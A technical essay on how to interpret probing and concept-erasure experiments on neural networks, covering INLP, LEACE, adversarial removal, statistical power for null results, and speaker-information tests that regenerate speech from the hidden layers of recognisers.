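If removing a property does no damage, the network may not use that property, or it may be able to restore it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) removes a measure of how spread out a galaxy looks. The R² of a linear probe falls from 0.90 to zero, but after the next attention step the property is nearly as decodable as before. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Researchers should therefore rerun the probe on every later layer after a removal.

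Elazar and colleagues also assume that a network cannot use a property if the probe scores at chance. This is true only if the probe can detect everything that the later layers can. For example, a linear probe misses a property that depends on whether two numbers differ, but the network's next layer may detect it. INLP cannot test whether the network uses such a property, because it finds no direction to remove. Researchers can instead change the property in the input or swap representations between inputs.

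| Decodable by the stated probe? | Damage to the network's output | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More than from random directions, and more than in a network that ignores the property | Later layers use the property, or something closely tied to it, as this layer represents it |
| Yes | More than from random directions, with no further control | Later layers use something that the removal took away, possibly a correlated feature |
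| Yes | No more than from random directions, though large | None about use |
| Yes | None, and probes on later layers also fail | The output measured does not depend on the property in the form removed here, though earlier layers may have used it |
| Yes | None, but probes on later layers succeed again | None about use |
| No | Some, after a change to the input or a swap of representations | The network may use the property in a form the probe cannot read, if the change affected nothing else |
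| No | None, or not tested | The stated probe did not find the property |

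## Deciding what a failed probe shows

When a probe scores at chance and nobody has tested the network in any other way, the result shows only that this probe did not find the property. The layer may lack the property, but many experimental faults produce the same score. In a decoder-only text model, a property of the text is rarely strictly absent, because the representations almost surely determine the whole text. A researcher has to rule out the other explanations before claiming more than "not found".

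### Faults that look like absence

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor optimisation or a wrong learning rate | The training loss stays near that of a constant guess, or every input gets the same label | Try several learning rates and seeds |
| Too little training data | The training loss is low but the test score is at chance | Plot the test score against the number of training examples |
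| Too simple a probe | The training loss levels off at a high value, whatever the learning rate | Train an MLP on the same data |
| Wrong layer | Chance at the chosen layer only | Probe every layer |
| Wrong pooling | Chance on the average over tokens or frames | Probe single positions, or several side by side |
| Labels out of step with the representations | Even easy properties fail | Probe something the layer surely carries, such as loudness |
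| Too few test items | A wide margin of error around chance | Calculate the margin |

The training loss is the quickest thing to check. With two balanced classes, guessing 50% for each class every time gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss stays there, the probe has learned nothing, even about its training examples.

One can test the training procedure by giving 100 training examples random labels and fitting a linear probe to them without regularisation. A probe with 768 inputs can almost always fit 100 examples perfectly, so the training loss should approach zero. If it doesn't, the problem is in the learning rate, the number of updates or the code. Because a probe can fit even random labels this way, a low training loss on a small dataset is no evidence that the layer represents the property.

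Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, report a failure of this kind with a description-length probe that used the variational code. With one common setting, the probe usually gave every input the same label, so its accuracy was 0.5. Judging by accuracy alone, a reader would have thought the representation lacked the information being probed for, but counting the predicted labels shows that the probe was at fault. Changing the number of layers and units in the probe helped. For their ordinary probes, they searched over five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and four batch sizes.

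A learning curve helps detect a shortage of training data. If the test score is 50% with 500 examples, 51% with 1,000, 54% with 2,000 and 58% with 4,000, the first result reflected a lack of data. A flat curve suggests that a lack of data was not the problem, though only for the range of sizes tested.

Pooling can hide a property completely. Suppose one number in a speech layer rises steadily from −1 to 1 over a question and falls steadily from 1 to −1 over a statement. The average is 0 in both cases, so a probe on the average can't tell them apart. A probe on single frames fails too, because each value occurs equally often in questions and statements. A probe that receives the first and last frames together separates questions from statements perfectly.

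### How many test items a null result needs

If a probe guesses on n balanced test items with two classes, its accuracy will fall within this distance of 50% about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 200 items the margin is about 7 percentage points, and with 2,000 it is about 2. A probe whose true accuracy is 55% would score within the margin of chance about 70% of the time with 200 items, but less than 1% of the time with 2,000. A score of 52% on 200 items is therefore very weak evidence that the information is absent.

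The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the property is the speaker's gender, 200 frames from ten speakers are worth little more than ten items.

Comparing two probes can take far more data. Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the probes gets right, to measure how much. They wanted a power of at least 0.8, meaning the test should detect a real difference in at least 80% of repeated samples. The table includes GloVe, a set of context-free word embeddings.

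| Comparison | Task | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Detect two swapped words | 256 were enough |
| GloVe with and without noise of variance 0.1 | Tense | 1,024 were enough |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 1,024 were too few, 4,096 were enough |
| GloVe with and without noise of variance 0.03 | Tense | Up to 16,384 |
| Linear probe and MLP, both on BERT | Detect two swapped words | 16,384 were too few |

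Each test set came with four times as many training items, so power also depends on how well the probes learned. The threshold for BERT and GloVe is uncertain because their average difference in accuracy was 3.6 points with 1,024 test items and 3.2 with 16,384, but only 0.9 with 4,096. Zhu and colleagues attribute the 0.9-point difference to some probes having trained poorly.

They also propose a formula for the number of training examples that a comparison needs, but the measured figures are more reliable. The formula depends on the number of possible probes. For a representation of D numbers and a probe with 32-bit weights, they give this as 2³² × (D + 1), but it should be (2³²) to the power D + 1. When D is 768, correcting the error would multiply the recommended numbers of examples by about 350, making the recommendations useless in practice.

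A probe may also fail because the property occurs in too few of the inputs. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes on six language models to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, and did the same for race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a word that indicated its label, the AUROC was 1.00 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of the sentences contained such a word and the rest had random labels.

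The models were the same in both tests. AUROC compares pairs of sentences, one from each class. Only 30% of the sentences in each class contain a revealing word, so in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs neither sentence does, and the probe can only guess. Even a perfect probe would score only 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. If 5% or 6% of 300 sentences were informative, the best possible AUROC would be about 0.55, and a significance test would distinguish this from chance only about half the time. Hai and Li recommend calling such an audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model "unbiased".

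In the 30% condition, they also probed every layer of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. The last layer was never the best. Using the best layer instead raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.06, and in five of eight cases that layer was 1 or 2. When every sentence was informative, the choice of layer hardly mattered.

Cross-validation widens the margin of error because the probes for different folds share training data. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, the scores varied about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the standard formula for AUROC predicts. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as five independent results was much worse. It produced false positives in 22% to 32% of runs on valid samples, instead of the expected 5%.

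### Positive controls

The margin of error doesn't show how strong a signal the whole procedure would detect. A positive control does. The experimenter adds an artificial signal of known strength to the real representations and weakens it until the probe misses it:

1. Scale the representations so that their numbers are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
2. Toss a coin for each example to give it a label of 0 or 1.
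3. Pick a random direction and shift the two groups apart along it by a gap of s standard deviations.
4. Train and test the probe on these labels, exactly as on the real ones.
5. Repeat with smaller gaps, and with several directions and sets of coin tosses for each gap.

The figures in the table are calculated for illustration, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes normally distributed representations of 768 numbers, 2,000 training examples and a simple linear probe that assigns each input to whichever of two classes has the nearer average.

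| Gap | Best possible accuracy | Expected accuracy of the trained probe | Outside the margin with 200 test items? | With 2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 80.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 69.1% | 62.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 53.7% | No | Yes |
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 51.0% | No | No |

If the probe scores at chance on the real property with 2,000 test items, the experimenter can report that the procedure would probably have detected a gap of half a standard deviation, but not a quarter. With 200 test items, the smallest gap in the table that the probe would usually detect is a full standard deviation.

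For the smallest gap, there is too little training data. An ideal probe would reach 55.0% accuracy, which 2,000 test items are enough to detect, but the trained probe has to estimate 768 weights from noisy examples. With 20,000 training examples, its expected accuracy would rise to 52.7%, just outside the margin.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with noise come close to a positive control because they measured how much data it takes to detect a disturbance of known size. When Hai and Li tested their theory on artificial data with a known gap, the trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times as many informative examples in a sample of a given size as an ideal probe would need according to the theory.

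A positive control tests only whether the probe can detect signals like the one added. Detecting a shift along one direction doesn't show that the probe could detect a property that depends on a combination of numbers. The control also can't reveal whether the real labels are misaligned with the representations, because the artificial signal has its own labels. Probing for an easy real property, such as loudness, tests for this misalignment.

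### When a stronger probe changes the result

*Graph Label Alignment* (Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for weak probes in its study of graph classification. The task is to classify whole graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One set of probes receives 48 numbers that summarise a graph's structure, and the other receives the average of its nodes' features. Neither set takes input from hidden layers. The score is the average accuracy of two classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries.

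If both scores are low, the labels may be noisy, the answer may depend on how structure and features combine, or the classifiers may be too weak. To check for weak classifiers, Akula and colleagues repeated the test on 17 datasets with five classifiers, adding a linear support vector machine, a small MLP and a method based on decision trees. They flagged a dataset if the average changed by more than five points.

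The clearest case was Letter-High, a dataset of small graphs in 15 classes. With the original classifiers, neither the structure summary nor the feature summary seemed to predict its labels well. The larger set of classifiers raised accuracy from 38.2% to 49.7% for structure and from 23.2% to 44.7% for features. The best graph network in the study reached 81.5%, so the probes still missed much of the signal.

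Averaging across classifiers is a poor way to look for missed information, because weak classifiers dilute the gain from a strong one. On the BZR dataset, the average fell by 7.2 points for structure and 11.1 for features, even though the five classifiers included both of the original ones. Picking the best classifier on validation data would be a better check.

Akula and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which neither summary can reveal the label. The classes contain the same graphs and the same features and differ only in which node has which feature. With two classes, the probes scored 27.3% for structure and 24.7% for features, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the data was split. Versions of the same graph with different labels probably ended up in both the training and test data, so a classifier that recognised a test graph gave it the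 other version's label. A score well below chance is therefore a reason to check for related items across the training and test sets.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

In adversarial training, an encoder learns its main task while a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict a protected attribute from the encoder's output. Each update improves the adversary but also changes the encoder to make the adversary less accurate. The encoder may therefore still represent the attribute even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance.

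Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this conclusion on Twitter messages in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. In one experiment, they trained an LSTM encoder to predict whether a message had contained a positive or negative emoji, and the adversary, an MLP with one hidden layer, to predict the writer's race. An automatic method assigned the race labels based on the writer's location and words. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy on held-out messages was 49.0%, where chance is 50%.

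They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same messages. It reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test messages, the margin of error is about one point, so luck can't explain the difference. The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes. In each case the adversary was at about 50%, but a new classifier did better:

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
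|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the message mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the message mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the message mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, though very little for gender and age.

The adversary's score describes one set of weights at one moment, while the encoder is still changing. Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that the encoder represents race as 1 or −1 in a single number, and training flips the sign whenever the adversary has learned it. The adversary's accuracy would stay around 50%, although a classifier trained on the frozen encoder could predict race perfectly. The new classifier was trained on an encoder that no longer changed, so it could keep training until it found the information that was still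 there.

Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had hidden the attributes only in its training messages. But when they trained new classifiers on 90% of those messages and tested them on the rest, accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. On messages not used to train the encoder, the classifier for race in the sentiment experiment was 59.7% accurate.

Stronger adversaries helped only partly. In the sentiment experiment, adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units worked no better than the original with 300. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. A researcher should therefore freeze the encoder and train new classifiers from scratch, preferably of several kinds, before claiming that an attribute is no longer decodable.

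### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, one of the removal methods in the repeated tests on BERT, needs no adversary. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that if every class has the same average representation, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The argument is short:

1. A linear probe gives a representation x the scores b + Wx, so its average scores for a class depend only on the class's average representation. If these averages are equal, the average scores are the same for every class.
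2. Cross-entropy is convex, which means that the average loss over varying scores is never lower than the loss at the average score.
3. Replacing all scores with their common average therefore can't increase the expected loss. The result is a constant guess.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If no linear predictor does better than a constant guess, the class averages must be equal. So even with unlimited data and perfect training, a linear probe's failure to lower the loss shows only that the classes have the same average.

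LEACE makes the classes' average representations equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It scales the data so that the variance is the same in all directions, finds the part that correlates with the labels, converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it. On BERT representations of short biographies, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

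LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear probes. In a four-point example, class A is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the points unchanged. But a probe that can multiply the two coordinates separates the classes perfectly, because the product is 1 for class A and −1 for class B.

Even a straight line gets three of the four points right. The rule "answer A if x + y is greater than 1" misses only (−1, −1). If a linear probe uses x + y − 1 as its score for A, the losses are:

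| Point | Class | Score | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 | A | 0.31 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −3 | B | 3.05 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 | B | 0.31 |
| (−1, 1) | B | −1 | B | 0.31 |

The accuracy is 75%, but the average loss is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, because the one confident mistake adds more loss than the three correct answers remove. A linear probe trained to minimise cross-entropy would learn weights of zero and perform at chance. The theorem is about loss, so it doesn't rule out a linear rule with better-than-chance accuracy. The claim in the LEACE paper's abstract that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is therefore too strong.

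*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which depends only on ranking. Suppose a feature equals 1, 1 and −2 for three examples of class A, and 0 for every example of class B. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a random example of A ranks above a random example of B two-thirds of the time, so the AUROC is 0.67.

After LEACE, a standard linear probe should fail on the data used to fit the removal, even if the representations still encode the property non-linearly. Its failure confirms that the removal worked as designed, but isn't evidence that the property is gone. Non-linear probes are needed to test for what remains. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear attack without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain a property in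 encrypted form.

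## Testing erasure by regenerating speech from a hidden layer

Researchers can also test a layer of a speech recogniser by turning its output back into sound. They freeze the recogniser, run recordings through it, and train a second network, the generator, to rebuild each recording from that layer's representations. A listener or a speaker-verification system then checks whether the rebuilt recording still sounds like the original speaker. If the layer has erased the information that identifies the speaker, the generator cannot reproduce the original voice.

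A generator is in effect a non-linear probe whose label is the whole recording. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, so the same generator can show what happens to the voice, the background noise and the words. It also trains without speaker labels, and they can test it on speakers not in its training data.

If a speaker new to the generator is recognisable in the regenerated speech, the layer must have carried information about that speaker's voice. *Neural Analysis and Synthesis* (2021), which describes a system for changing voices, reports that a network easily learned to rebuild spectrograms from wav2vec features alone, and infers that these features contain information about pitch and speaker. A failure is harder to interpret because the layer may lack the information, the generator may not reproduce it, or the judge may not recognise the voice.

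### Equal error rate

A speaker-verification system, or verifier, gives each pair of recordings a similarity score. It accepts the pair as the same speaker if the score is above a threshold. Suppose it scores five pairs of each kind:

- same speaker: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30
- different speakers: 0.65, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs rejected | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
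|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, here 20%. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), written for a competition in disguising voices, defines it as

EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ)

where P_fa is the share of different-speaker pairs that the verifier accepts, P_miss is the share of same-speaker pairs that it rejects, and θ is the threshold that makes them equal. A perfect verifier has an EER of 0%, and random scores give 50%.

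A verifier can have an EER below 50% without recognising individuals. Suppose it can detect only gender, and half of the different-speaker pairs consist of a man and a woman. If it rejects those pairs and accepts two-thirds of the rest at random, it wrongly rejects a third of the same-speaker pairs. It also wrongly accepts a third of the different-speaker pairs, because it accepts two-thirds of the half that share a gender. Its EER is therefore about 33%.

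### What the layers of a recogniser sound like

In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li and colleagues applied the method to end-to-end recognisers, which are single networks that turn sound into text without separate modules for pronunciation and grammar. Their main recogniser, VGG-LSTM, has four convolutional layers followed by five LSTM layers that read the recording in both directions. They trained one version on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, and a noise-robust version on the same recordings with added noise. They also built both versions of a second recogniser that has only the five LSTM layers.

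None of the four speech recognisers was accurate, so the results may not carry over to a good one. On clean test recordings, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) was 29.55% for the baseline VGG-LSTM and 22.51% for the robust one. For the LSTM-only versions, it was 30.98% and 25.45%.

For each layer, Li and colleagues trained a separate generator, which works in four steps:

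1. If the recogniser has reduced the number of frames, a linear map restores it.
2. A four-layer highway network, a feed-forward network whose learned gates let part of the input pass unchanged, takes the representation of one frame. It predicts that frame's mel spectrogram, the loudness in each of 80 frequency bands.
3. Training minimises the L1 loss, the absolute difference between the predicted and the true loudness, averaged over bands and frames.
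4. Standard signal-processing methods, with no training, turn the finished spectrogram into sound.

Li and colleagues restricted the generator to single frames because they wanted to know what remained in each representation. A generator with access to the whole recording could use other frames to fill in what one frame lacks.

ThinResNet, a verifier trained on about a million recordings of some 6,000 people, was used to identify the speakers. Its equal error rate (EER) on the original LibriSpeech test recordings was 3.34%. The table gives its EER on random pairs of reconstructions from VGG-LSTM. In the noisy condition, the noise was as loud as the speech.

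| Layer | Baseline, clean | Robust, clean | Baseline, noisy | Robust, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 4.47% | 4.38% | 23.18% | 23.15% |
| 2nd convolutional | 4.72% | 4.68% | 25.27% | 24.63% |
| 4th convolutional | 6.76% | 7.18% | 29.80% | 28.62% |
| 1st recurrent | 16.20% | 16.48% | 37.66% | 31.50% |
| 3rd recurrent | 32.87% | 30.03% | 44.56% | 34.91% |
| 5th recurrent | 48.12% | 48.07% | 48.13% | 46.22% |

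On clean speech, the baseline's EER rises from 4.47% at the first convolutional layer to 48.12% at the last recurrent layer, with most of the rise in the recurrent layers. The LSTM-only recogniser shows a similar rise, from 7.03% to 47.49%, and a second verifier gave comparable results. Because the pairs were random, about half of the different-speaker pairs would have differed in gender. An EER of 48% therefore suggests that the verifier could barely detect even gender in the last layer's reconstructions.

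People had the same difficulty in a listening test on the robust VGG-LSTM. They heard reconstructions of two different speakers and then a third recording, and had to choose which of the two was speaking in it. Most chose correctly for the layers before the first recurrent layer, but errors rose sharply after it. The test used at most ten triplets per layer, and the paper doesn't give the number of listeners. Li, Yuan and Lee put samples online, all made from recordings that were not used in training.

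The robust recogniser apparently suppresses noise while still keeping part of the voice. At the third recurrent layer, adding noise raises the EER by 12 points for the baseline but by only 5 for the robust recogniser. In one example, background piano music is still visible in the spectrogram rebuilt from the baseline's first recurrent layer but mostly gone from the one rebuilt from the robust recogniser's.

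This comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute figures. The generators and verifier have the same design for both recognisers, so their weaknesses should affect both about equally. Those weaknesses could undermine the claim that the last layer has erased the voice, because that claim depends on a single number being close to 50%.

### How a voice can disappear without erasure

The L1 loss is one possible cause. As *Arabic TTS with FastPitch* (2025) explains, a network that trains with this loss predicts the median whenever it can't tell which of several outcomes is right. Suppose three equally common speakers differ in the loudness of one frequency band, which is 4 for speaker A, 6 for B and 10 for C. The layer gives only weak evidence about who is speaking:

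| The layer's evidence favours | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Median loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 6 |

A probe that picks the most likely speaker would be right 43% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The generator outputs 6 in every case, so all three speakers sound like B and the verifier cannot distinguish them.

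Speech synthesisers have this problem in practice. *GrainSpeech* (2026) finds that L1 training produces spectrograms that are smoother than those of real speech, with less fine detail. *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech* (2022) reports that generators that don't average over possible outputs, such as flow models and generative adversarial networks, reduce the problem considerably. Averaging can't fully explain the smooth reconstructions, though, because it occurs only when the layer is compatible with more than one output. The reconstructions therefore still suggest that single frames in the deep layers no longer determine the voice.

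Several hundred frames together might still determine the voice. The recurrent layers use information from the whole recording, so they could spread the evidence about the voice thinly over many frames. A generator that takes one frame at a time can't combine this evidence.

The verifier may also fail because it was trained on natural speech. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, converted LibriSpeech recordings so that everyone spoke in the same target voice. A verifier trained on natural speech had an EER of 49.95% when comparing converted recordings with natural ones. When they retrained it on converted speech and converted both recordings in each pair, the EER fell to 4.71%, almost the same as the 4.61% on natural speech.

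Part of that improvement could come from comparing recordings processed the same way, which Li and colleagues also did. But in preliminary tests, Srivastava and colleagues converted the comparison recordings without retraining the verifier, and the EER was significantly higher than with retraining.

The more recent *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. It tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verifier, on recordings from a modern voice-conversion system, and the EER for the original speaker was 46.17%. The study's own system, trained on converted speech, reached 7.92% on speakers absent from its training data. Converted speech differs from a blurred reconstruction, so these figures don't show how much retraining would change Li and colleagues' results, but they do show that an EER near 50% can be due entirely to the verifier's limitations.

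Finally, the reconstructions become less intelligible in the same layers where the voice disappears. Li and colleagues measured intelligibility with STOI, which predicts how well people would understand a recording, and they attribute the decline to the loss of speaker information. But the last recurrent layer has to represent the words, because the recogniser computes its letters from that layer. If the reconstruction is hard to understand, the generator has failed to reproduce information that the layer contains, and it may have failed to reproduce the voice too.

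The recognisers' training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), probably contributes to this. A CTC recogniser outputs a letter or a "blank" for every frame, and usually marks each letter in only a few frames. Near the output, most frames may therefore represent little more than "blank", which gives a frame-by-frame generator almost no information for regenerating the speech.

Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to analyse an end-to-end recogniser by reconstructing speech from its layers. However, Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues had already reconstructed speech from a 13-layer CTC recogniser in *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017). They used gradient descent, rather than a trained generator, to adjust a sound until its activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those of the original recording.

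Reconstructions from their first layer were nearly exact. A listener could still recognise the speaker's gender in reconstructions from the last convolutional layer. In those from the two fully connected layers above it, the speaker was no longer identifiable and the words were hard to understand. Their method doesn't use an L1-trained generator and isn't restricted to single frames, so their results support the general trend that Li and colleagues found. The same doubt remains about the top layers, where the words and the voice again degrade together.

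### Checks that would separate the causes

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The L1 loss averages voices | Use a generator that produces one plausible recording instead of an average | The voice returns |
| The voice is spread over many frames | Give the generator the whole recording's representations | The voice returns |
| The verifier can't cope with reconstructions | Retrain it on reconstructions from the same layer and test it on new speakers | The EER falls below that for speech made from transcripts alone |
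| The generator can't render any voice from this layer | Add a description of the speaker's voice to the representations and retrain the generator | The EER stays near 50% |
| The layer holds the voice in a form that the generator misses | Train a non-linear speaker probe on the layer itself | The probe beats its baseline |

A retrained verifier has to be compared with the transcript baseline because it can learn to recognise people by what they say. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) automatically transcribed LibriSpeech recordings and had a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts, so nothing of the original voices could survive. A verifier trained on the synthetic speech still reached an EER of 34.8%.

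LibriSpeech readers usually read different books, and the verifier had learned to tell them apart by their texts. Its lowest EER, 7.9%, was for a speaker reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*. On EdAcc, a corpus of spontaneous conversations, its overall EER was 45.9%. An EER of 35% from a retrained verifier on LibriSpeech reconstructions would therefore not be evidence that any of the voice was left.

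Giving the generator a description of the voice is a positive control, like planting an artificial signal for a probe to find. If the description lowered the EER for the last recurrent layer from 48% to about 5%, that would show that the generator can reproduce a voice when working from that layer and that the verifier can recognize it. The original 48% would then be stronger evidence of erasure. The main test has to leave the description out.

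### Why the generator must not receive the speaker's identity separately

Systems that change voices normally give their generators a description of the voice to produce, so their output is poor evidence of what the underlying representation contains. *21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) compressed speech into a sequence of codes and rebuilt it from those codes and a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes a voice. Its training also penalised codes that revealed the speaker.

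They then combined one person's codes with another person's embedding. Listeners rated the output's similarity to the first person on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the same speaker. The output scored 1.38 when the two people spoke different languages, while recordings of two unrelated people scored 1.50. The listening test therefore suggested that the codes no longer contained the first person's voice.

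A classifier trained on the codes still picked the right speaker out of 41,481 in 5.14% of recordings, compared with 0.002% by chance. When the network producing the codes was trained without the penalty or the embedding, the classifier was right in 7.36%. Much of the speaker information the classifier could use therefore remained in the codes, although hardly any of it was audible. The embedding already supplied the voice, so the generator had little need for the traces of it in the codes.

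For this reason, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, gave their generator only the representation, so any information about the speaker in its output must come through the representation.

Their generator also avoids averaging. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns to transform random noise step by step into a spectrogram that fits the representation. For a recording x with representation r = f(x), the generator draws a sample from p(x | r), the distribution of recordings that could have produced r. If all of these recordings share a voice, the sample has that voice. If their voices differ, the sample has one of those voices rather than a blend.

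The network has about 67 million parameters, and its attention layers let it combine evidence from many frames. A separate network turns the spectrogram into sound. Torres and colleagues trained one generator for each representation on LibriTTS, a corpus derived from the same audiobooks as LibriSpeech. They used ECAPA-TDNN to compare each generated recording with real ones.

They also trained a linear probe to predict the original speaker's gender from the verifier's embedding of the generated speech. Always answering "female" would be right 52.9% of the time. These are some of their results:

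| Representation | EER | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| HuBERT, layer 6 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| HuBERT, clustered into 256 codes | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Recognition-trained features, continuous | 8.6% | 99.0% |
| Recognition-trained features, 256 codes | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Reconstruction-trained features, 256 codes | 15.7% | 99.2% |

To make the recognition-trained features, Torres and colleagues put a small network on top of frozen HuBERT and trained it with CTC to output text. Halfway through the network, a quantiser replaces each frame's vector with the nearest of 256 learned vectors. The continuous features come from just before this step.

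Quantising raises the EER from 8.6% to 46.6% and lowers gender accuracy almost to the majority baseline. Since the second half of the recogniser receives only the codes, nothing else in the continuous features can affect the text. So most of the voice information in those features can be decoded but isn't used. Showing this in an ordinary recogniser would take an intervention, but here it follows from the design.

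Neither training for recognition nor quantising removed the voice by itself. The reconstruction-trained features come from a network of the same design trained only to reproduce HuBERT's representations. They also use 256 codes, yet their EER is only 15.7%. Each code carries 8 bits, so at 50 frames per second, ten seconds of speech amount to 4,000 bits. Identifying one of a thousand speakers takes only about 10 bits, so the codes have ample room for the voice unless training leads the network to use those bits for something else.

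Quantising isn't essential either. When Torres and colleagues reduced the continuous recognition-trained features from 256 numbers per frame to 8, the EER rose from 8.6% to 39.7%. They conclude that recognition training separates the voice from the words only if the representation has too little capacity for both.

Speech generated from the clustered HuBERT features has the right gender 78.4% of the time, even though its high EER of 36.1% suggests poor speaker recognition. The layer can therefore retain a good deal of information about the voice without retaining enough to identify the speaker reliably.

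### How far the generator affects the result

Torres and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a generator three times as large. The EER fell from 36.1% to 34.8% for clustered HuBERT and rose from 46.6% to 47.7% for the quantised recognition-trained features. Gender accuracy for clustered HuBERT rose from 78.4% to 85.0%. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the exact figure for gender accuracy deserves little weight.

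They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the generator exaggerates the features that the representation encodes. A scale of 1 means no exaggeration, and their main results use 2.

| Representation | EER without guidance | EER with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, layer 6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ContentVec | 19.6% | 16.3% |
| Reconstruction-trained features, 256 codes | 18.8% | 15.7% |
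| HuBERT, clustered into 256 codes | 38.7% | 36.1% |
| Recognition-trained features, 256 codes | 46.2% | 46.6% |

(ContentVec is a network designed to produce representations that don't depend on the speaker.) The setting changes the EER by up to three points even though the representations are the same. It doesn't change the order of these five, so the large differences between them are probably real.

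Torres and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the information in each representation, because a better generator or verifier might recover more. But their paper also states that an EER of 50% means the representation contained no speaker information, which doesn't follow from a lower bound.

The verifier is the weaker part of the test, since Torres and colleagues did not retrain it on generated speech. In the VoicePrivacy competitions, retraining counts as the stronger attack, and *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) added a round in which attackers could train on disguised speech. Even a retrained verifier may be far from the best attack. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to beat a retrained verifier on seven systems for disguising voices, some of which use quantised features from a recogniser. The best attackers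 lowered the EER by a relative 25% to 44%, depending on the system. All the test recordings came from LibriSpeech, so some of this improvement may have come from the text.

Direct probes also detect more of the speaker's voice in quantised features than regenerating speech does. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained speaker classifiers on the features that voice anonymisation systems use to represent the words. Accuracy was 84.7% for a system with unquantised features and 16.5% for one with quantised recogniser features. Further training to remove the voice lowered the second figure to 3.6%, so the quantised features had still contained speaker information.

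In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered the activations in HuBERT's layer 6 into 1,000 codes and counted how often each code occurred in a recording. A classifier identified the speaker from these counts alone with 96.2% accuracy. Torres and colleagues used nearly the same number of codes (1,024) and got an equal error rate of 32.4%.

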